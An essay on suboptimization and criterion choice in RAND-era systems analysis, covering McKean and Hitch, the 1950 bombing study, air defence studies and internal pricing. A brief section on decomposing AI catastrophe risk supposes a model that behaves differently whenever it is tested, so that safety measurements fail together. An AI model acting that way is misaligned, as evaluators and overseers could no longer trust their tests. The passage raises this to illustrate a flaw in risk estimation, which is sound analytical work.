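# Suboptimization and the choice of criteria in systems analysis

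## What suboptimization and the choice of criteria mean

Suboptimization means choosing the best option for one part of an organization or problem, judged by that part's own criterion. Large organizations work this way because nobody at the top can make every decision. But a part can do well by its own criterion while the whole does worse. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked largely for the US Air Force, set out this problem in the early 1950s.

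In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (April 1953), Roland McKean described suboptimization with the example of an ordinary firm. The sales department tries to get the most sales per dollar of selling expense, the production department the lowest cost per unit of output, and a foreman the fewest rejects in the month. McKean pointed out that any of these criteria may lead the firm to sacrifice profit, even though they all look like good management.

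McKean gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the first $10,000 of selling expense brings in $200,000 of sales, a second $10,000 would bring in another $100,000, and the firm keeps 30 cents of each sales dollar after paying for production. The first outlay alone yields $20 of sales per dollar spent and a profit of $50,000. Adding the second lowers the ratio to $15 but raises the profit to $70,000. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the ratio will refuse the second outlay. A foreman can also cut rejects by running the machines so slowly that orders go unfilled. McKean thought that government offices were in a worse position. An office may count licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist, and there is usually no overall profit figure to expose the loss.

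### Operations research and systems analysis

McKean was speaking in a lecture series on operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among ways of carrying out an operation. He said his lecture simply elaborated points that his colleague Charles Hitch had made. Hitch established RAND's Economics Division, headed it for thirteen years and later became an Assistant Secretary of Defense, according to *Charles Hitch*, a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The two men later wrote *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960), which treated military planning as a problem of choice at several levels: how much the nation has to spend, how much of that should go to security, and how well the defence departments use their share.

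Operations research came into wide use in the Second World War. Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, gave as a typical problem the choice of formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The aircraft, their number, the bombs, the targets and the enemy's defences were all given, and the obvious criterion was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. After the war, RAND's analysts tried the same methods on forces up to fifteen years in the future, as in their 1950 study of a bombing force. The aircraft, the bases, the defences and the kind of war were now unknown. Operations research extended to future systems, with uncertain objectives, costs and circumstances, came to be called systems analysis, though Hitch saw no sharp line between the two. Both need an objective, alternative ways of reaching it, the cost of each, a model that connects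 them, and a criterion for choosing the preferred alternative.

### Objectives and criteria

An objective is what the decision-maker ultimately wants, such as security, profit or welfare. McKean used the economist Frank Knight's remark about steam engines to show why the objective has to come first. Energy is never lost, so an engine's total output always equals its total input, and an engineer who counted every output would find every engine 100 per cent efficient. Efficiency is a meaningful measure only after someone has decided which output is useful. An engine that wastes fuel may still be an efficient way for a particular business to make money.

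A criterion is the test an analyst uses to rank the options. McKean's example was a maker of industrial machinery that wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. Its researchers might pick the system with the largest expected profit, if they could project it. Otherwise they might look for the most revenue at a given cost, the most deliveries at a given cost, or the lowest cost of a specified service. Only expected profit comes close to what the owners want, but it is the hardest to calculate because the researchers would have to trace each system's effects on sales, then revenue, then costs throughout the firm. So they use a test they can calculate more easily. McKean called this a "proximate" criterion, an indicator that the analyst hopes will move with the objective.

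Even a firm with perfect accounts would face some of this difficulty, because "maximum profit" has no single meaning when the future is uncertain. In *What Can Managerial Economics Contribute to Economic Theory?*, Hitch and McKean (1960) describe a manager choosing between two courses of action. One could yield anything from a profit of a million dollars to a loss of half a million; the other will almost certainly yield $250,000. If the first could produce only its two extremes, each equally likely, both courses would have the same average result. Which one maximizes profit would then depend on the manager's attitude to risk, which the accounts don't record. Profits that arrive in different years raise the same problem.

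Military planners are worse off because they often lack a common unit for gains and costs. Hitch observed that they count gains in targets destroyed or in the probability of deterring a war, and costs in crews, aircraft and dollars. These quantities often cannot be added together, so a criterion is almost always a proxy for the real objective.

Whether something is an end or a means also depends on a person's role. Delivery within 48 hours is an end for the dispatcher but a means for the sales director, whose sales are a means to the owners' profit. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, held that there is no essential difference between means and ends, or among the levels of the hierarchy they form. The fixed objective a client gives an analyst is usually a proxy that someone else chose for a higher-level goal.

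McKean had a joke about how badly a proxy criterion can fail. A motorcycle policeman outside Chicago kept catching the same driver, who finally had his car rebuilt to do 120 miles an hour. The next time the policeman chased him and began to close the gap, the driver accelerated out of sight. The policeman had been judging his own motion by the gap between the two vehicles, a method that had worked well enough on every earlier chase, so he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off.

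### Incomplete optimization

Full optimization would mean using the decision-maker's true objective to compare every possible use of their resources under every possible course of outside events. McKean gave three reasons why no actual study does this.

The analyst considers only a few alternatives. If the machinery firm compares rail shipment with a truck fleet of its own and overlooks air freight, it may miss the best answer. Adding air freight would still leave out other options, because alternatives need not resemble each other. The firm could spend the same money on bookkeepers or overhead cranes, just as a household could spend it on pianos or gumdrops. The number of possible systems also grows quickly. Hitch calculated that a bomber problem with ten variables contains more than a thousand systems if each variable can take two values, and more than a million if each can take four.

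The analyst also considers only a few contingencies. Management may move the plant, or trade may boom on the West Coast, and either event could reverse the ranking of trucks and trains. Hitch warned against replacing such uncertainties with best guesses. If a plan depends on ten independent guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent.

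Finally, the criterion is imperfect. A delivery system that minimizes the cost of 48-hour service may raise the cost of shipping other goods or deliver parts in poor condition, and the criterion measures neither effect.

An analysis that leaves out some options, some contingencies or part of the objective is an incomplete optimization. McKean thought it impossible to show that incomplete optimization in general leads toward what the decision-maker wants, and he acknowledged that some instances may do worse than flipping coins.

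### Suboptimization

McKean reserved the word suboptimization for one kind of incomplete optimization, which results from dividing decisions among levels. An administrator below the highest level chooses among a fairly narrow set of options, using a criterion specific to that level. In the US government, officials near the top divide the budget among departments and broad programmes, and administrators further down divide each share among projects and operations. Corporations divide decisions in the same way, down to the foreman who draws up the work schedule. Individuals also suboptimize. Someone who has set aside a sum for clothing chooses a suit within that sum, without weighing the suit against next month's rent.

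Optimizing incompletely is not always suboptimizing. A company president who compares two sites for a new plant and forgets a third has optimized incompletely, but has not suboptimized, because the president has no superior with a wider view. More time, data or imagination might add the missing site, whereas the sales manager with the bonus may have all the data and still choose wrongly for the firm.

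Dividing decisions among levels of an organization does harm mainly because of what each level leaves out of its calculations. One such omission is opportunity cost, which is what a resource would have yielded in its best other use. Suppose the delivery department finds some of the firm's trucks standing idle. If the firm could only sell them, using them costs their resale value. If another department could put them to better use, the cost is higher, and the delivery department may never hear of it. The shadow price of a shared resource, such as trucks, is the value of one more unit to the whole organization.

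The other omission is spillovers, the gains or costs that a choice in one unit of an organization causes in another. Delivering some parts by truck may leave other shipments too small to fill a railway car, and so raise another department's freight bill. The trucks may also bring gains elsewhere, since the firm can paint advertisements on their sides. McKean compared these effects to a standard example in economics, a factory whose soft-coal smoke raises its neighbours' laundry bills.

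He advised the lower level to adopt the criterion that top executives would adopt if they examined the same problem. A higher-level criterion, in this sense, is the test that whoever is responsible for the whole would use. Suitable prices can sometimes lead the lower level to make choices that meet this test without consulting the top. McKean supposed that soldiers who buy their own clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department would wish. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, he expected them to make choices that the department would like much less.

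Hitch and McKean regarded suboptimization, the breaking of problems into manageable pieces, as necessary but dangerous. Later management writing often uses the word for a fault to be stopped, in which a department serves itself at the company's expense. RAND describes Hitch's paper *Suboptimization in Operations Problems* as an analysis of the "possibilities, limitations, and dangers" of the practice. McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, also treated suboptimization as inevitable, and saw inconsistent criteria as the resulting risk. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, said that researchers must cut problems down to a workable size, and can still reach valid conclusions if they choose criteria consistent with higher-level objectives. If a problem is separable, the analyst can solve its parts one at a time without changing the best answer for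 the whole. Marshall (1953), in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, proved for a simple case the theorem behind one rule for allocating scarce resources.

### The criterion problem

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, argued that the usefulness of operations research depends above all on how shrewdly researchers choose their criteria, and that they had mostly chosen carelessly, taking the first plausible measure that came to mind. If several came to mind, they did the calculation with each and compromised among the answers, or let a commander do so. Hitch thought that using the wrong criterion meant answering the wrong question, and that unless the field learned to evaluate criteria, its quantitative methods might prove "worse than useless" to clients in government and industry.

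Two claims run through all this work, and they are not equally well supported. One is that a local criterion can mislead about the whole. McKean illustrated this with hypothetical firms, which prove that the conflict is possible but not how common or how large it is. Hitch used a real case, the Air Force interceptors of the early 1950s. Their weapons gave each aircraft an estimated 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it intercepted, which most experienced officers thought very good by the standards of the last war. RAND's analysts looked at the whole defence system and found that getting an interceptor into firing position cost so much that even lavish spending on its weapons would scarcely change the total. Heavier armament would raise the system's capacity to destroy bombers by nearly half and reduce the aircraft's performance by only about 5 per cent, so it was a large error to be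 satisfied with the existing weapons. Hitch conceded, however, that some officers had probably reached the right answer without formal analysis, by thinking about the system as a whole.

The other claim is that no method supplies the right criterion. Hitch reported in 1955 that after eight years of trying, RAND had found rules about which criteria to avoid but few generally useful rules for choosing one, and he saw no substitute for good judgement. A year later he sounded more hopeful, saying that the field had no body of theory for choosing criteria because it was young, and that it ought to develop one. The two statements are compatible if theory can rule out bad criteria without singling out the best. Hitch's account of the difficulty suggests that it can, since he also held that decision-makers differ in their ultimate values, and more theory would not remove that difference.

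### AI catastrophe as a problem in parts

AI catastrophe means harm from artificial intelligence on a civilizational scale, including human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Researchers can't study it by counting past cases, and the ways it could happen involve computer security, biology, military affairs, politics and the training of AI systems. Because no one person is expert in all of these, researchers use decomposition, which means splitting the question or the event into parts and estimating each part separately. One team may measure whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, while another measures how often a monitoring program catches forbidden actions. Each team, like a department in McKean's firm, has a narrow problem and its own test.

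The firm's owners can tell from the annual profit figure that something has gone wrong. Nobody is in that position for AI risk as a whole. A common cause, meaning a single factor, may also make several parts fail, or several estimates err, together. For instance, a model that behaves differently whenever it is under test could spoil both teams' measurements, and neither team would find the fault by comparing its results with the other's.

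## RAND's 1950 bombing study and the criteria it used

RAND's economists took up the problem of criteria after their colleagues had spent four years on one very large study. The *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis* (R-173), completed in March 1950, advised the US Air Force on which atomic bombs and bombers to buy next, but the Air Force rejected the advice. According to a later RAND account, the study is generally regarded as the first major application of systems analysis and the source of the name.

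Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, examines the study using RAND's own reports and the work of historians Andrew May and David Jardini. He concludes that the study's criteria and assumptions led to a recommendation that the Air Force was right to reject. But the study also relied on forecasts of budgets and weapons that soon turned out to be wrong, so the bad recommendation does not by itself prove that the criteria were bad.

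### The question and the three ratios

The work began in 1946 with the practical aim of giving the air force useful information about the bombers it would have in the next few years. RAND's managers also had a much grander hope of creating a mathematical science of warfare. They shared this idea with Warren Weaver, who had run the government's Applied Mathematics Panel during World War II. Weaver wanted to calculate the "military worth" of weapons as the largest excess of return over cost, much as a firm calculates profit.

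Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the US Eighth Air Force in England, took charge of the main analysis in 1947. He tried to put every component of an atomic attack on Soviet industry into equations. The number of equations kept growing, and it looked as though he would need well over a hundred just to relate a bomber's shape, weight, engines and performance. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade used game theory to analyze duels between bombers and interceptors. They calculated that an interceptor in a certain position would destroy the bomber 60 per cent of the time, but interceptors in roughly that position had succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the Second World War.

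In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to recommend a diameter for a new atomic bomb. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, used the request to press Paxson for results by January 1950, and Paxson narrowed the question. He assumed the Air Force had a fixed amount of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode, and a fixed sum of money to buy, operate and maintain a striking force for four years. He then asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial strike. Even so, the finished study covered about 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber.

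Paxson's team ranked the aircraft by three ratios. The first was damage divided by a fixed cost, without regard for losses. The top aircraft by this measure was a turboprop, an aircraft whose turbine engines drive propellers, with a gross weight of about 107,000 pounds. The same turboprop ranked first in damage per pound of aircraft lost. A heavier one, of about 170,000 pounds, ranked first in damage per aircrew lost, probably because losing a large aircraft counts more than losing a small one when losses are measured in pounds, but not when they are measured in crews.

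The team recommended bombers that cost little, flew a long way without refuelling, and performed just well enough to hit the Soviet Union's key industries once. The Air Force could not determine from any of the ratios whether it mattered more to save aircraft or to save crews.

### The Air Force's objections

The Air Force was already committed to jets. In October 1948 it had agreed with Boeing on an all-jet design for the B-52, its future long-range bomber, and in November it had ordered 87 B-47s, its first all-jet bombers. Paxson's recommendation arrived sixteen months later and would have meant reversing that commitment, so its rejection is weak evidence that the Air Force had a better criterion.

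General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's centre for military education, wrote to the chief of staff in June 1950 expressing dismay at the "budget" bombers, and had his staff critique the study in detail. They argued that its conclusion depended heavily on the assumption of small budgets, and that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more to spend. They also objected that Paxson's team had considered only one strike and so had given no value to bombers that survived it and could fly again.

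A hypothetical example shows why the number of strikes matters. Suppose the same money buys either 100 turboprops or 50 jets. In each strike, half the turboprops and 90 per cent of the jets get through, hit one target each and return. In a single strike, the turboprops hit 50 targets and the jets hit 45. After a second strike with the surviving planes, the jets have hit about 85 targets in total and the turboprops 75.

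### Criteria and forecasts

The budget assumption soon proved wrong. In January 1949 President Truman had proposed to limit national defence spending to $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, three months after Paxson's team finished, and the Defense Department's budget authority passed $47 billion for 1951 and $60 billion for 1952. This was a forecasting error. Choosing the aircraft that does the most damage for a fixed sum may be a reasonable test, but it can still select the wrong aircraft if the sum is wrong. An analyst can guard against that by repeating the calculation with larger sums to see whether the preferred aircraft changes.

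The study's forecast of weapons was also wrong. Paxson's team assumed that the United States would still have only atomic bombs in 1960, with yields equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT. In late January 1950, Truman announced that the country would pursue the hydrogen bomb, which would have a yield in the millions of tons. The announcement probably came too late for the team to start again. The first hydrogen bomb entered service in 1955.

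The assumption of a single strike is harder to classify, because it looks like a poor criterion but was also partly a poor forecast. The Air University staff could already see the flaw in 1950. Early that year, however, the Strategic Air Command, which flew the atomic bombers, had more than 200 aircraft able to deliver atomic bombs, and the country had about 170 bombs. Planning for one strike was not foolish with those numbers, since a surviving bomber is worth much less if there is no bomb left for it to carry. By 1959 the stockpile held more than 12,000 weapons. Two of the three ratios also did count losses, and neither selected a jet. The Air University staff claimed only that a study of several strikes was likely to favour a jet.

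Watts emphasizes the B-52's long career. When he wrote, 76 of those built in 1961 and 1962 were still in service, and the Air Force expected to fly them until at least 2040. He also suggests that choosing turboprops would have led the Air Force to neglect the jet engines that power its fighters and bombers today. These are good reasons to think that a test confined to one strike undervalued an aircraft that the Air Force could adapt to other uses. They are weaker evidence against the turboprop itself, because the Air Force never built that force and never fought the war that Paxson's team had in mind. Wartime analysts could change a convoy's size and soon see the result, but nobody could check Paxson's answer that way.

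Later analysts continued to consider turboprop bombers. Barlow (1951), in *RAND Air Defense Analysis*, assumed that by 1958 the Soviet Union might have one, similar to a B-47 with turboprops, that could bomb the United States and return without refuelling. At the end of 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *1964* described three candidates for the American bomber of the 1970s, including a long-endurance aircraft that would probably use turboprop engines.

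Two other RAND economists, Alchian and Kessel, questioned selecting a single best aircraft so early. Their 1954 paper, *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The choice between unique and diverse actions in weapons acquisition* (2022), they contrasted committing to one system with keeping several options open and choosing later, based on what had been learned. Keeping options open costs more at first but commits the buyer for a shorter time. If the Air Force had done this, it would have depended less on Paxson's forecasts, whichever ratio it used.

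Better forecasts of budgets and bombs would not have settled what the bombing was for. Watts points out that the all-out strike on industry was an unstated measure of success. The United States might instead have wanted a limited first strike that gave Moscow a reason to halt an offensive in Europe, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Damage to industry is a poor test of either. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan had warned in a 1948 RAND paper that nobody could define military worth without considering the total objectives of military action.

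### The 1948 air defence study

RAND had already produced a study that began with national objectives. In December 1946 General Carl Spaatz, chief of the Army Air Forces, asked for a detailed study of air defence and suggested that RAND do it. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, directed the study. RAND issued the revised report in February 1948 as Research Memorandum 28 (RM-28).

Lipp's group devoted the first half of its ten-page report to assumptions about policy and the enemy. The group assumed that a central purpose of American policy must be to prevent a major war, and that the Soviet Union and its satellites were the only enemy with the potential to mount an atomic attack. It also assumed that the Soviet Union would probably be able to strike first, because American laws and traditions would not permit a massive attack without warning or provocation.

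Lipp's group also noted that one atomic bomb could destroy a city. An air defence that stopped 90 of every 100 bombers would have been extraordinary in the Second World War, but if the bombers carried atomic bombs, the ten that got through might destroy ten cities. The group suggested that the country would have to rely mainly on its own atomic forces, kept in constant readiness, to deter an attack. It thought that a "really first-class intelligence system" would provide more air defence than any conceivable defence system for the same money.

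Watts and May admire this study, and Watts thinks that Lipp's group asked the right questions. Jardini found it as mired in complexity as the bombing study. It also left much of the Air Force's request unanswered. The Air Force had asked what defensive weapons could do technically and whether the country could afford them, and Lipp's group did not try to propose a system. The United States built one anyway, and by mid-1957 it had 58 battalions of Nike anti-aircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors. Lipp's group had reasoned from a higher-level criterion, but officials still had to choose among missiles and interceptors, and RM-28 gave them no test for doing so.

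### The economists' reply

In January 1951 Armen Alchian, Hitch, Andrew Marshall and three colleagues wrote *What Is the Best System?* (RAND D-860), the earliest formulation of the criterion problem that Watts knows of. They argued that specialist knowledge and long computations cannot identify the best system without a valid criterion, and that some of the criteria in use could separate good systems from bad only by accident.

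The economists began with an ideal, a "social utility function" that would give each possible choice a single number for its value to the nation, counting every gain and loss. They said that nobody had such a function or knew how to derive one, so they proposed to suboptimize, using tests that give incomplete answers but agree with the ideal as far as they go.

To find such tests they borrowed a mathematical device, the separation of variables, and split part of social utility into two functions that add together:

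U = G(x) + C(y)

Here x stands for results such as Soviet targets destroyed, which raise social utility U, and y stands for the resources used, which lower it. If the split is valid, an analyst can rank forces of equal cost C by their results G without knowing the whole of U, because the force with the highest G also has the highest U. The analyst cannot use this ranking to decide how much to spend in total, because targets and resources have no common unit.

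An analyst still has to decide what goes into each function, and the economists thought that choosing the objectives always required judgement. They said that the true cost of a bombing system includes the lives lost and the opportunity cost of the resources. A dollar figure leaves out part of this cost and generally excludes the value of the aircraft that survive.

The paper contrasted this approach with "engineering" criteria, which maximize the ratio of some physical output to some physical input. The economists argued that maximizing such a ratio normally leads to a wasteful system, for two reasons. An air force that keeps adding one input while holding the others constant gets less and less from each addition. Also, because more than one input is scarce, getting the most out of one usually wastes others. For example, a designer can reduce the weight of aircraft lost by spending more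 on electronics, training and ground crews, none of which is counted in damage per pound of aircraft lost.

This criticism fits damage per pound lost and damage per crew lost better than it fits the first of Paxson's ratios. That ratio divided damage by a fixed cost, which does not change the ranking, so it compared damage at equal cost, as the separated function allows. The faults were that Paxson's team left out the crews and aircraft lost and counted the damage from only one strike. A ratio whose denominator can vary also hides the scale of an operation, an error that Hitch and McKean later put first in their list of mistakes.

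### Barlow's air defence study and the turn to components

RAND attempted one more study on Paxson's scale, Edward Barlow's comprehensive analysis of air defence. Work on it began before Paxson's team had finished, although RAND dates the start of the analysis proper to late 1950. Barlow first planned 54 component analyses for the opening phase. His team later reduced the number of subprojects to seven.

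In March 1951 Barlow described how his team first compared weapons of the same general type, using a measure called "bombers killed (max.)". This was the number of bombers a weapon could kill, for a fixed annual budget, if every unit came into action and none ran out of targets. Barlow knew the real number would be much lower, but he thought the measure was safe for comparing similar weapons. It did not work for comparing missiles guarding one city with interceptors covering a whole region, because attackers might never come near the missiles.

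For that comparison the team estimated what fraction of each kind of weapon a Soviet attack would meet. They then calculated the budget each weapon would need to keep the destruction of American targets to a fixed level. Barlow also compared weapons by the number of skilled electronics staff they required, since he expected such people to be scarce. The team thus used a simple measure to compare weapons of the same type, and a measure closer to the purpose of air defence to compare different types.

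The division still depended on assumptions that could change the answer. Barlow's team compared weapons as if the radar network worked perfectly, and considered its real performance only after selecting the weapons. But Barlow listed ground radar among the things that determined how well interceptors would perform against low-flying bombers, so the team might have chosen different weapons if it had compared them using the network's real performance.

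The measure of damage was also incomplete. The team counted the percentages of critical industry destroyed and of people in large cities made homeless. They did not count deaths, because these depended so much on shelters and warning, so they could not compare the value of another squadron of interceptors with that of another set of air-raid shelters. The team also neglected what American bombers might do to the Soviet striking force. Lipp's group had wanted the country to rely mainly on those bombers, though to deter an attack rather than to blunt one.

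After Barlow's team completed the study in 1951, RAND's management decided that researchers should stop attempting analyses as broad as his and Paxson's and instead select "key component problems in which large payoffs may exist". In 1952 management also abandoned the goal of a mathematically rigorous science of warfare. These decisions made suboptimization normal practice at RAND.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), a later success for RAND, considered only how the Air Force should base its bombers. *Defense Decisions* (1961) says that operations research had a spotty record in national defence and that large-scale models played a subordinate role in its greatest successes. RAND's course outline *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* uses the air defence and base studies as examples of intermediate criteria, which it calls "useful but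 not final".

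## Deciding where to divide a problem

When RAND turned to component problems, its analysts had to decide where one component ended and the next began before they could calculate anything. Barlow had compared weapons as if the radar network were perfect, although radar partly determined how well the interceptors would perform. He had divided the problem between parts that affected each other. With a better division, an analyst can solve the parts separately and still get the right answer for the whole.

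Economists had worked out when this happens. Hitch wrote in 1953 that he knew of no discipline except economics that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level suboptimization are related. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, a follow-up in the same journal, applied the standard tools of economics to the army's allocation problems.

### Two departments and one price

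Suppose a firm has 100 truck-days a month to divide between two departments. The first earns 6√x thousand dollars from x truck-days, and the second earns 8√y thousand dollars from y truck-days. Returns diminish in both departments. The first department would earn $6,000 from its first truck-day but only about $300 from its hundredth.

One more truck-day is worth 3/√x to the first department and 4/√y to the second. If these values differ, the firm can gain by moving a truck-day to the department where it is worth more. The best split therefore makes the two values equal, with 36 truck-days for the first department and 64 for the second. The first then earns 36 and the second earns 64, for a total of 100. An even split would earn about 99, so the firm loses little by getting the division slightly wrong.

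At the best split, one more truck-day is worth 0.5 to either department. This is the shadow price of a truck-day. If head office charges each department 0.5 per truck-day and lets it take as many as it likes, the first will take 36 and the second 64. Neither department needs to know anything about the other. Head office does not need to know the two formulas either, because it can adjust the price until the requests add up to 100. At a price of 0.4 the departments would ask for a total of about 156 truck-days, and at 0.6 about 69.

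The general result requires that the value of the whole be the sum of what the parts earn, that each part's earnings depend only on its own share, and that all the shares come out of one fixed total. Suppose that at some price, each part chooses a share that maximizes its earnings minus what it pays, and these shares exactly use up the total. Then no other split of the total can earn more. Under any other split, no part can have higher earnings after payment, because it was already doing as well as it could at that price. The parts together still pay the same amount, since they use the same total, so their combined earnings cannot be higher.

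In 1953, Marshall proved a simple case of the theorem behind the so-called "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. For a more general case, he referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's paper on the basic theorem of welfare economics, the study of which allocations make people better off.

The proof assumes that a suitable price exists. Diminishing returns ensure this, but without them there may be no such price. Suppose each department needs 60 truck-days to run a delivery route at all, and earns 60 if it has them. The firm has only enough truck-days for one route. At any price below 1, both departments will ask for 60 truck-days, and at any price above 1, neither will ask for any, so someone at head office has to choose which route to run.

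Increasing returns at one level can disappear at the next. Enthoven and Rowen (1961), in *Defense Planning and Organization*, gave the example of bombers trying to get past enemy defences. A larger raid can saturate the defences, so doubling the number of bombers may more than double the number that get through. But the damage done by each additional bomber falls sharply, since the first arrivals hit the best targets. An analyst who measures damage instead of counting the bombers that get through is therefore likely to find diminishing returns.

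### Spillovers that a budget can correct

Now suppose the first department's trucks block the yard, and each truck-day it uses lowers the second department's yield by 0.2. The old split of 36 and 64 truck-days then yields a total of 92.8 instead of 100. The first department's accounts do not show the second's loss of 7.2, so it has no reason to change the split.

The best split is now about 21 and 79 truck-days, which yields about 94.4. Head office can reach it by setting those budgets directly, or by charging the first department an extra 0.2 per truck-day and lowering the common price to about 0.45. If it added the charge but left the common price at 0.5, the first department would take about 18 truck-days and the second 64, leaving about 18 idle.

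Changing the split recovers only 1.6 of the 7.2 that the spillover costs. The firm might recover much more if the first department changed the way it worked. Suppose the department could load its trucks at night, when they are in nobody's way, but would earn 5 per cent less from any given number of truck-days. The firm could then earn about 98.2, with roughly 34 truck-days for the first department and 66 for the second. But the first department would not choose to load at night under any split, because it earns more from the same truck-days by loading during the day.

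Enthoven and Rowen, two RAND economists, drew a similar distinction for military forces. They imagined two managers, each designing one system, and a coordinator who divides the money between them. If neither system affects the other, each manager needs to know only his own equipment, his budget and the prices of his supplies. The coordinator needs to know what an improvement in each system would cost and how much it would add to overall performance. They had the coordinator set budgets instead of prices because planners can usually rank military results but seldom measure them on a true scale. Budgets also make the additive form unnecessary. The coordinator can allow for any relation between the two results and overall performance, provided that each manager does as well as possible with his budget.

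When the outputs of two systems interact, the coordinator's job is harder, but the managers can still work separately. For example, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) could retaliate more strongly if it had more warning of an attack, however that warning was produced. The coordinator can account for this benefit by giving the warning system more money. If one system harms another, its manager might serve the country better by leaving part of his budget unspent, but the coordinator can cut the budget instead of relying on him to volunteer.

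The managers cannot work separately if the design of one system affects what the other can do. SAC's choice of bases affected how many aircraft an enemy would need to send to do a given amount of damage. A large raid is easier to detect than a small one, so the choice of bases also affected the cost of adequate warning. An officer responsible only for bombers would ignore that cost. Similarly, moving some air defence weapons to SAC's bases might slightly weaken the protection of cities, but it could strengthen the deterrent so much that the cities would be safer overall. A commander who judged air defence by the number of bombers stopped short of cities would have no reason to move them.

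If the effect runs in only one direction, the coordinator can help design the system that causes it and leave the other manager alone, but he then needs to understand both systems in detail. Enthoven and Rowen found the same difficulty with taxes and subsidies on particular inputs. These could in principle lead both managers to the best design, but a coordinator who knew enough to set them correctly could solve the whole problem himself. He could also experiment with different taxes and budgets, but Enthoven and Rowen thought this would take an infinite number of trials.

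### Dividing by input or by mission

The strength of these interactions depends on where the analyst divides the problem. In 1961 Congress and the armed services divided the defence budget by type of expense: personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, research and development, and construction. Enthoven and Rowen wanted to divide it by purpose instead, into categories such as strategic offence, continental air defence and antisubmarine warfare.

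They asked what a committee would need to know to divide the aircraft budget well among bombers, tankers, transports and fighters. The committee would have to know how much one more bomber would add to SAC, how much a stronger SAC would add to the strategic offensive, and how much a stronger offensive would add to national security. It would need a similar chain of estimates for an interceptor in the air defence system. All of these estimates would depend on what other committees were deciding at the same time about crews and bases.

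The aircraft committee therefore had no criterion that covered everything it bought. Its choices also interacted strongly with those of the other committees, because a bomber needs a crew and a base. The offensive and defensive forces affect each other too, but Enthoven and Rowen judged those effects weaker and easier to manage. They recommended dividing a problem so that as few interactions as possible remain between the parts, and so that those that do remain are between outputs where possible.

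They argued that the existing division of the budget was dangerous in military construction. Congress approved construction projects one by one, and the services could not move money between construction and other categories. They wrote that the services therefore built too little and neglected shelters and dispersed bases, without which the bombers might not survive to serve as a deterrent. They did not estimate how much this cost. They inferred the waste mainly from the structure of the budget, so their case is plausible, but it does not show how much a budget divided by mission would save.

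When a problem is divided by mission, several organizations can still work on the same mission. Enthoven and Rowen opposed merging the Army with the Marines, or the Navy's strategic forces with the Strategic Air Command, because they expected rivals to find better methods and expose each other's mistakes. A higher authority would divide the money between them. They defended overlapping research projects for the same reason, and because nobody can know at the start which one will succeed.

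### Internal prices

Charging departments for what they use can bring the benefits of a well-divided problem without moving any boundaries. In the early 1950s, as McKean noted, the Navy had begun selling clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free on request. This gave the units a reason to notice that these goods and services had other uses. Without such charges, trained people or maintenance are free to an operating command when available and unobtainable otherwise.

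McKean's contrast between clothing and weapons shows where such a system stops working. A soldier who ruins his boots suffers most of the consequences himself, so a clothing allowance gives him roughly the right incentive. A soldier who saves money by buying fewer hand grenades also endangers the rest of his unit. He pays the full price of the grenades from his allowance but gets only part of the benefit. Lowering the price might help, but the right discount would depend on what the unit was doing and what everyone else was carrying.

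Goods that several parts of an organization share present a different difficulty. Suppose a radar costs 10 and would be worth 6 to the bomber force and 6 to the air defence force. Neither force will buy it alone, although together they would gain 2. The coordinator could buy it and charge each force 5, but would first have to find out what it is worth to each, and both have a reason to understate this. Charging for each warning once the radar exists would make matters worse, because a second user adds nothing to the cost. Enthoven and Rowen compared warning to what the economist Paul Samuelson had called public goods, which benefit many people at once and which a market cannot ration.

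Prices also work badly when two goods are worth little without each other and separate offices buy them. Suppose a missile and its shelter cost 40 each and are worth 100 together but nothing separately. If the missile office expects no shelter, it is right not to buy the missile, and the shelter office can reason the same way. Neither office then buys, even though both prices are correct, and the country misses a gain of 20. One office with a budget of 80 would buy both.

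Enthoven and Rowen proposed something similar for two cases in which the division of responsibilities had left a service without control of protection it depended on. The Army's infantry needed close air support, and the Air Force's SAC bases needed local defences. Under their proposal, the protected force could buy as much protection as it wanted but would have to pay for it.

### Nearly separable problems

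Few real problems are exactly separable, so it helps to know how much an analyst loses by treating them as if they were. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how organizations make decisions, used the example of a safe to show how much dividing a problem can gain. The safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts altogether.

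The safe is an extreme case because each click is a perfect test of whether one dial is right for the whole combination. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, was more interested in systems whose parts affect each other weakly, which he called nearly decomposable. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

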